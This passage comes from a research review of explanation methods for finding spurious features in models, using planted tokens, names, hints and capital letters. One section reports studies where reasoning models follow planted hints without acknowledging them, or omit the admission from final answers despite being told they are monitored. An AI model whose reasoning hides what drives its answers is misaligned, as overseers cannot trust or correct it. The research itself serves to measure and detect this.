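where R is the correlation between changes in the attributions and changes in the output, and F is the average effect of removing each feature, weighted by its attribution. Adding the irrelevant word raised the score from 60.9% to 70.8% for SHAP, but only from 58.0% to 58.5% for LIME. In image tests, attributions shifted visibly towards an irrelevant bright pixel. A correction that penalises unstable attributions reduced the rise by 1.8 points on average.

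Changes in this score are more informative than its level. When the toy tagger tags "Paris" in "She flew to Paris", removing the capital lowers the probability by 0.268 and removing any other cue lowers it by less, so F can't exceed 0.268. Even a perfect explanation would have an inversion score of at least 0.52, because when one cue is removed, the others still support the tag. Tan and colleagues find some inversion in every method they test, but a score above zero is weak evidence of inversion.

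### Following a planted name through the network

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural feature and looked for it inside the model. They made one actor's name appear only in positive film reviews and another's only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the reviews. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained planted names, inserting the name from the negative reviews into positive ones lowered accuracy on them from 84% to 54%. At 1%, the model misclassified every review in which the name conflicted with the review's sentiment.

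To find the parts responsible, they ran the model on a review with the planted name and replaced one component's activations with those from the same review with a neutral name. If the output changed, that component mattered. The largest effects came from a few attention heads, which move information between words, in the late layers. The first layer apparently retrieved something about the name, and the late heads used it to push the output towards one label.

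They tested this account by copying only the activations along that route from a review with the "bad" actor into one with a random name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the name itself was present, so the account explains a little over half of the effect. Switching the heads off cut the average damage caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than a point.

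Eshuijs and colleagues then built an attribution method on these heads. It multiplies the attention a head pays to each word by how strongly that word's information favours one label. They tested how well its scores separated planted names from random names of the same length and gender, a useful control within a single model. The method ranked planted names above random ones about as well as LIME did, but with a wider gap between their scores. It also needed only one pass through the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

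They point out a weakness in their method that would matter for other features. If a model gathers the meaning of a sentence at its final full stop, the method would highlight the full stop. They tested only names, and a model may process a capital letter differently.

### Planting a hint in a prompt

A written explanation doesn't rank tokens, but researchers can plant a hint in the prompt and see whether the explanation admits to using it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version. A model first answers a multiple-choice question. The experimenter asks again after adding that a Stanford professor favours some other option, chosen at random. Only the cases in which the model switches to that option count, and another language model judges whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Then

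acknowledgement rate = switched answers that mention the hint / all switched answers.

Some switches to the hinted answer may happen by chance. With four options, a model that changed its answer at random would choose the hinted one a third of the time. Repeating the question without the hint would show how often the model switches to that answer anyway.

In early tests of reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models with six kinds of hint and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. Hints that appealed to consistency had the lowest rate, 35.5%.

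These percentages depend heavily on the judge. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same cases and found overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 points. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to please, the gap was 43.4 points. Often the model mentioned that a professor had suggested B, then worked through the problem to reach B. A keyword search counts this as an admission, but a judge who asks whether the hint served as a reason may not.

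The result also depends on which text the judge reads. By a keyword count, Young's models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. Young suggests that the models suppress the admission, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the gap varies with the hint. Models mentioned the hint in the reasoning but not the answer in 55.4% of cases when it was hidden in metadata, and in 38.7% when it came from a professor. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models acknowledged a hint to please the user in 43.6% of cases. When asked afterwards, they said they had seen it in 89.1% of cases, though a model can see a hint without using it.

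Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They looked for a stated decision to tailor the answer, because a model can mention a preference in its reasoning without saying that it will follow it. They planted signs of a user's views, such as political leanings, in either the user's message or material returned by a software tool. Some cues were explicit statements of the preference, and others required the model to infer it from emails or browsing history.

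All 15 models stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when it came from a tool than from the user's message. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, although the wording of the cue was identical. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. A hint test that places the cue only in the user's message may therefore make a model look more open than it will be when it works with tools.

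Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue. But each question has two sides, and answers followed the planted preference only about half the time, so some answers probably matched it by chance. An explanation of those answers could leave out the cue and still be accurate.

A model's explanation can also wrongly report that it used a cue, just as a highlight can fall on a watermark that the model doesn't need. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) checked for this. For one kind of cue, DeepSeek R1 mentioned the cue in 59.4% of switched answers, but only 63.0% of its mentions came with a switch. The acknowledgement rate should be reported with this second figure because a model that mentioned every cue it saw would have a perfect acknowledgement rate.

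Researchers also disagree about what it means when a model's written reasoning doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that such reasoning can still be faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates the effect a prompt has on the answer through the written reasoning from the effect that bypasses it, and estimates each by blocking parts of the model's attention. If a hint leads a model to write a wrong step, and that step produces the answer, the text contains the answer's immediate cause. A reader could find the mistake there but wouldn't learn that the hint caused it, which an auditor looking for a spurious feature needs to know.

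Training can change whether a model mentions a hint that it follows. *CRoS* (2026) describes a number puzzle on which seven differently trained versions of a model all switched from the correct answer, 1, to the hinted answer, 0. Only two mentioned the hint, and one of those was trained with the method the paper proposes.

### From planted features to natural ones

Nobody audits a model to find a feature that they planted themselves. The tests matter because of a further inference:

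1. The test model relies on the planted feature.
2. The explanation names the feature because the model relies on it.
3. The natural feature is like the planted one in every way that affects the explanation.
4. The audited model is like the test model in those ways too.
5. So the explanation would name the natural feature if the audited model relied on it.

Experimenters have strong evidence that the test model relies on the planted feature when they run both accuracy checks or randomise the labels. Whether the explanation responds to that reliance is much less certain, because few tests include a suitable control, and the watermark study, which did include one, found almost no response. That study covered only images, so it doesn't show that text methods fail in the same way.

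The argument is weakest where it assumes that planted features resemble natural ones. A token such as "#0" always predicts the label when it decides the case, occupies one place and has no meaning. Capital letters predict names imperfectly, occur throughout a text and are correlated with spelling. Imperfect features can also lower accuracy. When Eshuijs and colleagues let a planted actor appear in the "wrong" class 20% of the time, the name still reduced accuracy by about four points on the reviews where it pointed to the wrong label. An explanation that finds every "#0" might miss an effect of that size.

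The audited model may also differ from the test model, which matters because gradient length was excellent on BERT but poor on an LSTM. The faithfulness of written explanations may vary as much between tasks. *Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) used the method of Matton and colleagues to edit concepts already in the question instead of planting hints. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.61 for faithfulness on questions about social bias and 0.17 on medical ones. With only 20 questions in each set, the margins of error overlap, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

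A failure on a planted feature is more informative than a success. If a method can't find a single token that determines every label, there is little reason to trust it with a weaker, more spread-out cue. A success means the method is worth trying, ideally on a planted feature much closer to the one the auditor suspects. Even then, people may not notice the feature an explanation points to, and only a test with people can show whether they do.

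### Planting capital letters

For a name tagger, an experimenter can easily plant the suspected feature itself, capital letters. The experimenter would put a news collection in lower case, choose 10% of the words at random, capitalize them and label them as names. Spelling and context would then not predict the labels, so a tagger could succeed only by using capitals.

F1 is a better measure than accuracy, because a tagger that never tagged anything would label about 90% of the words correctly. Without capitals, the best strategy is to tag every word, which gives a precision of 0.1, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.18. The tagger trained on planted capitals should score close to 1 on new text of the same kind, and one trained on the same labels without the capitals should score no more than about 0.18.

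A control tagger would learn from the real names, in text with a random 10% of the words capitalized. The text would have just as many capitals, but they would be unrelated to which words are names. To confirm that the tagger ignores capitals, the experimenter should change the case of words in new text and check that the tags stay the same.

For each tag, the explanation method would then rank properties such as letter case, spelling, neighbouring words and position, instead of whole words. Precision at 1 is the share of tagged words for which letter case ranks first. It should be near 1 for the tagger that needs capitals and near 0 for the control. If it is high for both, the method is responding to the presence of a capital letter.

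The experimenter could then move towards ordinary text by restoring the real names and capitalizing 60% of them, then 80%, then all, with fewer stray capitals on other words each time. At each stage, the experimenter would edit the letter case to measure how much the tagger relies on it, and a faithful explanation should give case more weight as that reliance grows. Several training runs would be necessary because taggers of the same published design have differed greatly in how much they depend on capitals.

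A similar test would work for a language model's written reasoning. The experimenter would put one wrong option in capitals, count how often the model switches to it, and check whether the reasoning mentions the capitals. As a control, the experimenter would put an unrelated word in capitals. There might be very few switched answers to examine if letter case barely affects the model, as with the two long-reasoning models that Dillitzer and colleagues tested.

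## Whether explanations help people find and repair the dependence

An explanation that ranks letter case first is useful only if someone notices what it implies and acts on it. One test of its usefulness is whether people who don't know about the feature find the model's dependence on it more often with the explanation than without it. They should then be able to act, for instance by rejecting the model, retraining it or not using it on speech transcripts.

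### Finding a dependence or confirming one

Confirming that a model relies on a suspected feature is much easier than discovering the feature in the first place. If an auditor suspects that a tagger relies on capital letters, they can lower-case some text and count the lost tags without any explanation. An explanation could add much more when the auditor has no suspicion and so doesn't know which edit to try.

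Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) observe in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that explanations have often exposed features researchers already knew about or suspected, but seem to do poorly at exposing unexpected ones. In their example, an engineer receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray.

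They planted signals in hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each signal marked a single class. Two signals, a hospital tag and a pattern of vertical stripes, were visible. The third was a blurred background, which they count as non-visible.

To confirm that a model relied on a signal, they added the signal to images that lacked it and that the model had not assigned to the marked class. The spurious score is the share of these images that the model then assigned to the marked class. They counted a model as reliant if it had a score above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every signal and class.

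They tested attribution, concept activation and a method that ranks training images by their influence on the model's error for a given image. They scored each attribution map by its similarity to an ideal map that marks only the signal, on a measure that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Maps from models that relied on the tag scored between 0.47 and 0.88, but maps from models that relied on the blur scored only 0.13 to 0.35. Maps from normal models still scored 0.41 to 0.81 on images with the tag. Clark and colleagues found the same kind of false alarm with watermarks.

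### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and left the other uninformed. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

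| What participants saw | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Reliant model, uninformed | Reliant model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led uninformed participants to reject the model that relied on the surface feature. Among informed participants, only those shown concept activation explanations rejected it, and only when the signal was visible.

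All three explanations did make uninformed participants more doubtful, lowering the reliant model's median rating from 4 to 3, and the differences were statistically significant. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, accordingly gives a milder summary, that attribution maps help people detect spurious correlations under some conditions. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3. A low rating also wouldn't show that someone had identified the signal, since people can distrust a model for other reasons. The medians are also coarse, and informed people who saw only predictions rated the reliant model above the normal one.

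### How concept activation works

Concept activation tests whether a model's output is sensitive to a property that the user chooses. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the version that Adebayo and colleagues tested, known as TCAV. It has four steps:

1. Collect inputs that have the property, such as pictures of striped objects, and a random set for comparison.
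2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, v, represents the property.
4. For each input x in a class, such as zebras, calculate how the class score h changes when the activations f(x) move slightly in that direction.

The last step gives a slope,

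S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

and the TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S is positive. Even a meaningless set of examples produces some direction, so the analyst repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with different random sets, and discards properties whose scores don't differ consistently from 0.5.

For the toy tagger, we can treat the three cues as the activations. If the two sets contain the same words with and without capitals, v points along C, the slope is 6 for every word and the TCAV score is 1. But the score is also 1 for known names and for helpful contexts, whose slopes are 2, because it depends on the sign of each slope and not its size. Kim and colleagues note that an analyst could use a measure that takes size into account. The choice of examples also affects v. If the first set were capitalised city names and the second were random lower-case words, v would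 mix the capital with the list of names.

Kim and colleagues also tested how well people read attribution maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in the image, and varied how often the caption matched the class. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed which cue each network relied on, and the TCAV scores closely matched that accuracy. Fifty people then looked at attribution maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time (guessing would give 50%), and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

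The participants knew the caption was a candidate because the question named it, so the maps failed even to help them confirm a suspicion. The experiment doesn't show that people would have done better with TCAV, since the participants never saw its scores.

TCAV is of little use for discovering a dependence because someone must first think of the property to test. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only ordinary clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not distinguish models that relied on the surface feature from normal ones. They also tried a variant that uses segments of the images as candidate concepts. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples they tested, and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

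### Where capital letters fall

A capital letter is as visible as a hospital tag, but much easier to overlook. A highlighted tag looks out of place on an X-ray, so an engineer may well ask why the model needs it. If a name tagger's explanation highlights "Paris", the highlight looks right. The engineer doesn't think of the capital as a separate feature, so nothing prompts them to ask whether the model relies on it.

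Reliance on capitals is probably closer to reliance on the blur than on the tag in how easily people can discover it, although these experiments used only images and did not test this. It is easier to confirm than reliance on the blur or the tag, because one line of code produces matched examples for concept activation.

An auditor would learn more from the highlights on a few ordinary words that the model mistakes for names than from those on hundreds of correctly tagged cities. For example, if an explanation marks "Yesterday" at the start of a sentence as strong evidence for a name, the capital letter is the likely cause of the mistake.

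### Information that people may not see

People may fail to find a dependence because the explanation contains no information about it, or because they can't see the information that is there. To tell these cases apart, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human reader with a classifier.

The researchers added a small square, a stripe or noise to simple images of shapes. For each of these signals, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested how accurately it identified which kind had produced each explanation from the remaining 60 models. This accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range of scores across the three signals for two collections of images.

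| Explanation | dSprites (flat shapes) | 3dshapes (solid shapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

On 3dshapes, attribution maps were enough to identify the kind of model at least 98% of the time, even when the image had no planted signal and came from an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person might use.

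They also criticise the similarity measures of Adebayo and colleagues. In an artificial test, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known signals, almost the same as perfect maps at 1.000. The divergence score fell from 0.823 to 0.512. This weakens the comparison of maps in the earlier study, but not the ratings people gave.

The divergence scores are less encouraging for an auditor than they look, because the classifier could use labelled explanations from 140 models and had to recognise only one kind of planted signal. An auditor usually has a single model and no labels. If the signal was absent from the normal models' training data, the classifier may also have detected that the signal was new to those models, rather than that the other models relied on it. A balanced control like the one in the watermark study would therefore be better.

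### Is the method or the display at fault?

For the models trained on 3dshapes, the attribution method seems to have preserved information that the display did not convey. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) showed people attribution maps as plain masks, contour lines or heatmaps and asked whether each map matched the object in the picture. The drawing style affected their answers. People were also more willing to accept maps that covered too much than maps that covered too little, so they might accept a highlight that extends from a knee onto a hospital tag.

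A better drawing can't separate the three invented taggers, however, because all of them give "Paris" a word score of 8. Their scores for "Yesterday" differ, with 6 for the toy tagger, 8 for the one that uses only capitals and 0 for the one that uses only the list. The method can therefore tell the taggers apart, but only when it is used on several well-chosen words. So the problem can lie in the choice of inputs as well as in the method and the display.

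Some newer tools therefore summarise many explanations at once. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a method that cuts out the stretches of sound that explain a classifier's decisions, has several audio-language models describe them, and uses a language model to identify the concepts that recur. This gives the reader a named concept to investigate instead of many highlighted recordings. On data with controlled correlations, the method revealed, for example, that a classifier used laughter to detect applause.

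The same approach could work for a name tagger, depending largely on the examples. Given "Paris", "London" and "Smith", a language model would probably describe the highlighted words as names. It would be more likely to mention capital letters if the list also contained "Yesterday" and "However".

### DISCO: searching for rules

Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, look for rules that hold across a whole dataset, such as "if a review contains 'because he's', the model calls it negative". Their program first collects phrases that occur often in the training texts. It then measures how strongly each phrase s goes with a prediction y:

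NPMI = log(P(y | s) / P(y)) / −log P(s, y).

This is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The program keeps the strongly associated phrases and inserts each one into other contexts that the model is undecided about. If the model still gives the predicted label an average probability above 0.7, the phrase becomes a rule.

For BERT on long film reviews, this reduced 350 frequent phrases to 228 and then to 154 rules. On single sentences from reviews, it reduced 125 phrases to 17 rules. A person can read lists of that length, which is an advantage over inspecting thousands of separate highlights.

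To test detection, Zhang and colleagues added four-word decoys, such as "one two three four", to 20% or 80% of the training texts. Either 60% or 90% of the texts containing a given decoy shared a label. DISCO found every decoy on MultiRC, a question-answering dataset. When the decoys were in 80% of the texts and matched the label 90% of the time, it also found them on the film reviews and a climate fact-checking dataset, but not reliably on the single sentences. Strengthening the link to the label improved detection more than making the decoys more frequent. DISCO may have been right to miss some decoys at 60%, because learning such a weak cue would do little to improve a model's predictions.

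Four machine-learning developers also judged which rules were bad reasons for a prediction. They agreed completely on the MultiRC rules. On one model's rules for single sentences, they agreed slightly less than chance would predict, mainly because the rules were as short as "n't". Agreement shows that people read the rules the same way, which is useful, but no comparison group had to find bad reasons without the rules.

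As it stands, DISCO would not find a dependence on capital letters, because its patterns are sequences of words. It might return a long list of cities and surnames, each a correct pattern. The short programs that Ravuru and Srivastava use as candidates are more flexible because they can check letter case directly.

The final check would work well for capitalisation if someone added it to the candidates. When the context gives no evidence, the toy tagger assigns any capitalised word a probability of at least 0.953 of being a name, so "capital letter means name" passes. "The word is on the list of names" fails because listed words get only 0.269 when they are in lower case.

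### Training a model to have better explanations

Once somebody has found a dependence, explanations might also help to remove it. In explanation-guided learning, people mark the parts of each input that ought to matter, and training uses those marks:

total loss = error on the task + λ × guidance loss,

where λ sets the strength of the guidance. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, asked whether this changes what a model relies on or only how its explanations look.

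They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in a corner, a background that matched the type of clothing, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut agreed with the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, but only at random in the main test. They compared four guidance objectives:

- Sufficiency also trains the model on the clothing alone, with everything else masked.
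- Uncertainty trains it to be unsure when the clothing is missing.
- Invariance penalises attribution outside the clothing.
- Alignment rewards an attribution map that matches the outline of the clothing.

Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. Invariance and Alignment raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points. Even the small gains may be overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ from five values by accuracy on the same test.

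They also measured reliance directly, by subtracting accuracy on images with only the shortcut from accuracy on images with only the clothing. The sufficiency objective again gave the clearest improvement, mainly for patches and for strongly correlated backgrounds. Uncertainty was the least reliable objective for accuracy, and using all four objectives together did not consistently combine their benefits.

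The toy tagger shows how an explanation can improve while the model keeps its dependence. Suppose we replace 6C in its formula with 6(3C² − 2C³). This still equals 0 without a capital and 6 with one, so the tagger's output is unchanged for every word. But the new curve is flat at both points, so a gradient-based explanation now gives the capital 0 instead of 60% of the total. An objective that rewards low attribution to capitals would score this version higher. Real networks may not use this trick, but the example shows that the objective allows this kind of solution.

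Sufficiency is harder to satisfy in this way because testing it changes the evidence. When the patch is missing and the label stays the same, a model that uses only the patch gets the answer wrong.

Explanations also did not always become more faithful when the model's behaviour improved. When backgrounds matched 95% of the labels, Sufficiency improved accuracy and reduced reliance on the background, but all six explanation methods did worse on a removal test. For patches, the combined objective shifted the explanations towards the clothing, but the model's own reliance seems to have shifted less.

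*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) is more favourable to explanation-based repair, which generally did better than the alternatives in its tests on image models. The most consistent method uses explanations to generate altered training images that break the link between the shortcut and the label, so its success fits the finding that changing the data works best.

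Many of the other methods need to know which training examples contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to label these examples automatically by grouping similar attribution maps, but this worked poorly for complex features and very rare groups. Repair therefore often depends on first discovering the shortcut, which people find hard. If the shortcut is capitalization, one line of code can label every word, but only after somebody has thought to check for it.

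### Colour tints and text in capitals

The model's reliance on the tint was hard to repair because the tint covers the clothing as well as the background. Masking everything except the clothing leaves the shirt tinted, so the model can still use the colour. Invariance and Alignment were more competitive here, but their gains were small and inconsistent. It isn't clear what a better attribution map would look like, since attribution on the shirt could reflect its shape or its tint.

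Text entirely in capitals poses the same problem for the spam filter that scores a message by the share of its words in capitals. If people mark the suspicious words and training keeps only those, the remaining words are still in capitals and the share is still 1. An explanation that concentrates on the marked words would look better, but the filter would still rely on capitals.

But the difficulty here is with masking, and letter case allows a better edit. Lower-casing a spam message removes all its capitals but keeps the words and the correct label. Training on such copies supplies the examples that masking can't. A similar edit, such as randomly recolouring the training images, might work for the tint, but Dembinsky and colleagues did not include one among their objectives.

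Mayhew and colleagues added lower-case copies of the training text to their name tagger's training data, which recovered nearly all the performance it had lost on lower-case news. They did not need attribution maps or human marks because they already knew which feature to change.

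## Whether an explanation lets an observer predict the model

Someone who understands why a tagger gives "Paris" its tag should be able to predict how it will tag other words. Researchers can test for this understanding without knowing what the model uses. They show people the model's explanations and count how often those people correctly predict its output on other inputs. Simulatability is how well an observer with the explanation can make these predictions.

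In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) distinguish two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the observer sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input with the model's output and predicts what the model will do with an edited version. With the toy tagger, the observer might predict whether it tags "Smith" in a new sentence (forward) or whether it would still tag "Paris" in lower case (counterfactual).

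### Predicting the model instead of the right answer

Anyone who reads English can predict a good name tagger's outputs fairly well without knowing anything about it, by deciding which words are names and assuming the tagger is right. If the tagger is right about 95% of words, this strategy predicts 95% of its outputs, so people would do well with any explanation or none. But the strategy fails on the words that matter most to an auditor, such as "Yesterday" at the start of a sentence, which the toy tagger wrongly tags as a name.

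Hase and Bansal blocked this strategy by choosing test inputs so that, for each label, the model was right on half and wrong on half. An observer who always gives the true label then scores 50%. Knowing that the toy tagger tags every capitalised word would help an observer do much better, because they would expect it to tag "Yesterday" and to miss many lower-case names.

Their forward test has four phases:

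1. People study 16 inputs with the true labels and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They return to the first 16 inputs, now with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the new inputs again.

The change in accuracy from the second phase to the fourth is the estimated effect of the explanations. People never see explanations of the test inputs, because some explanations reveal the answer; LIME, for instance, comes with a predicted probability. People also have to answer every question, so a very narrow rule gets no special credit for the few inputs it covers.

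The counterfactual test has only two rounds, one without explanations and one with them. People see the original inputs and outputs in both rounds. About half of the edits to the inputs change the model's output.

A weakness of the forward test is that people study the examples twice and answer the same questions twice, which might improve their accuracy even without explanations. A control group that repeated all four phases without explanations would measure the effect of repetition alone.

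Hase and Bansal collected over 2,100 predictions from 32 undergraduates about two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Before seeing explanations, people predicted 62.7% of the outputs correctly for reviews and 70.7% for income. LIME raised accuracy on income by 11.3 points. Explanations that compared an input with a similar known case raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points. These were the only statistically significant gains in 20 overlapping comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one, so the evidence for them is modest. The margins of error were also wide enough that the study could have missed useful effects of the other methods.

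How people rated the explanations didn't reliably indicate whether they would predict the model correctly. For reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points.

In one failure, the model called a review positive, and the explanation was a rule that the word "bittersweet" was enough for that output. An edited version of the review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made other changes, and the model called it negative. The rule didn't help people predict this because it doesn't cover reviews without "bittersweet". Similarly, the rule that the toy tagger tags capitalised words doesn't cover lowercase "paris".

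### Three explanations of text detectors

People have good intuitions about which words make a review positive, but few know what distinguishes text written by a language model. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) tested explanations in this harder setting, using answers written by people or by ChatGPT.

The study used three detectors. Two were versions of RoBERTa. One was trained on ChatGPT's answers and was 99% accurate, and the other was trained on output from the older GPT-2 and was 92% accurate. The third, DetectGPT, compares the probability that a language model assigns to a text with the probabilities it assigns to slightly altered copies. The study used a version of DetectGPT that needs less computation, which was 74% accurate.

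Each detector was paired with three explanation methods:

- SHAP estimates each word's Shapley value, its average contribution to the verdict. The version they used shows a score for every word.
- LIME fits a simple model to the detector's outputs for copies of the text with some words masked. It shows the ten words with the most weight.
- Anchor searches for a few words that usually preserve the detector's verdict when other words change. A rule might be that a document containing "delve" gets the verdict "machine" 70% of the time.

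To check faithfulness, Schoenegger and colleagues used the pointing game. They mixed sentences by people and by ChatGPT into hybrid documents and recorded how each detector classified them. An explanation scores a hit if its most important word comes from a sentence whose true author matches the detector's classification. An Anchor rule's score is the average over its words. SHAP scored 0.692, Anchor 0.589 and LIME 0.546, compared with 0.565 for random word scores.

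The game assumes that a verdict of "machine" comes from the machine-written sentences, which is reasonable for an accurate detector but not guaranteed. SHAP's lead came from the two RoBERTa detectors. On DetectGPT, SHAP scored 0.635 and LIME scored 0.631. In a removal test on texts that the detectors had classified correctly, masking SHAP's top ten words lowered accuracy by 50.4%, no more than masking ten random words did (51.2%).

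Then 36 computer science students went through the four phases, each with one detector and one explanation method. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how much each explanation helped them understand why the detector reached its verdict.

| Method | Accuracy before explanations | Accuracy after explanations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.755 | 0.778 | 3.06 |
| Anchor | 0.694 | 0.699 | 2.57 |
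| LIME | 0.741 | 0.644 | 3.60 |

No method significantly improved people's predictions, although Schoenegger and colleagues had tried to make the task feasible by matching each test document with a studied one that had a similar explanation. LIME made people significantly worse at predicting the detector, yet they rated it the most useful of the three. They also rated it highest for helping them understand how the detector worked and for whether it would help them predict the detector.

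Only about a dozen people saw each method. Each person gave 18 answers, but the significance test treats all the answers as independent. The harm from LIME is therefore less certain than its p-value of 0.006 suggests, although accuracy fell for all three detectors. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that showing only ten words was part of the problem.

The researchers balanced the documents by the detector's verdict, but not by whether the verdict was correct. When a detector is right 99% of the time, an observer can predict its verdicts about as well by guessing who wrote each text as by understanding the detector. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't easily separate the effect of the explanations from people's growing familiarity with the two kinds of text.

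The study is a poor guide to detectors that rely on one surface feature. Schoenegger and colleagues removed two sources of documents because remnants of web crawling made the human texts trivial to identify. If a detector relied on such a remnant, people might need only one highlighted string to predict its output. The remaining differences were probably spread over many words and phrases, which makes it hard to use single highlighted words to predict the detector's output on the next document.

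### Fluent explanations and confident readers

If highlighted words are hard to use, a language model can turn them into clear prose. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Quality Without Usefulness*, on a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote short explanations from the SHAP scores. In an earlier study, explanations produced this way had scored over 4 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The same two language models, rather than people, read the explanations and made 2,730 judgements about 60 weeks.

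In one experiment, readers who had the SHAP scores estimated how large the forecast's error was. They chose the right range 45.0% of the time without a written explanation, 47.9% with one, and 45.8% with an explanation of a different week. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 respectively. The differences in accuracy were not significant. The rise in confidence was significant with the correct week's explanation and just missed significance with a different week's, so much of it may come from having any explanation at all. But the rise was small, and in another experiment, adding a written explanation to the scores did not significantly increase confidence.

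The readers had to predict the model's output in only one of the five experiments. They predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same after changes to its three most influential inputs, and were right 57.9% of the time with the written explanations and 53.3% without. The difference was not significant, though a study of 60 weeks could easily miss a moderate benefit.

The largest effect of the written explanations was harmful. Lukassen and colleagues made the forecasts unreliable by falsifying the past consumption figures, lowering them in cold seasons and raising them in warm ones. The readers recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation and 15% with one, even though the explanations correctly described how the model had used the false figures. So an accurate explanation of a model can make a reader less likely to notice that the model is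 failing, at least when the reader is a language model.

### From ALMANACS to Normalized Simulatability Gain

Language models often serve as the observer in these tests because people are slow and expensive. An early benchmark of this kind, *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4 to predict how likely two small language models were to answer "yes" to questions on 12 topics, such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. The questions came from templates with five blanks. Some phrases appeared only in the test questions, so that GPT-4 couldn't succeed just by interpolating between examples. For each test question, GPT-4 saw explanations for the ten most similar examples, but not for the question itself.

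None of the four explanation methods clearly beat having no explanations. For one model, the average error was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 to 0.10 with them. For the other, it was 0.08 without and 0.08 to 0.10 with. (The error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so 0 is perfect.)

These models are long out of date, but it still matters that Mills and colleagues avoided questions with objectively correct answers when they designed the benchmark. If a model usually gets calculus questions right, a calculus lesson would help an observer predict its answers, even though the lesson contains no information about the model.

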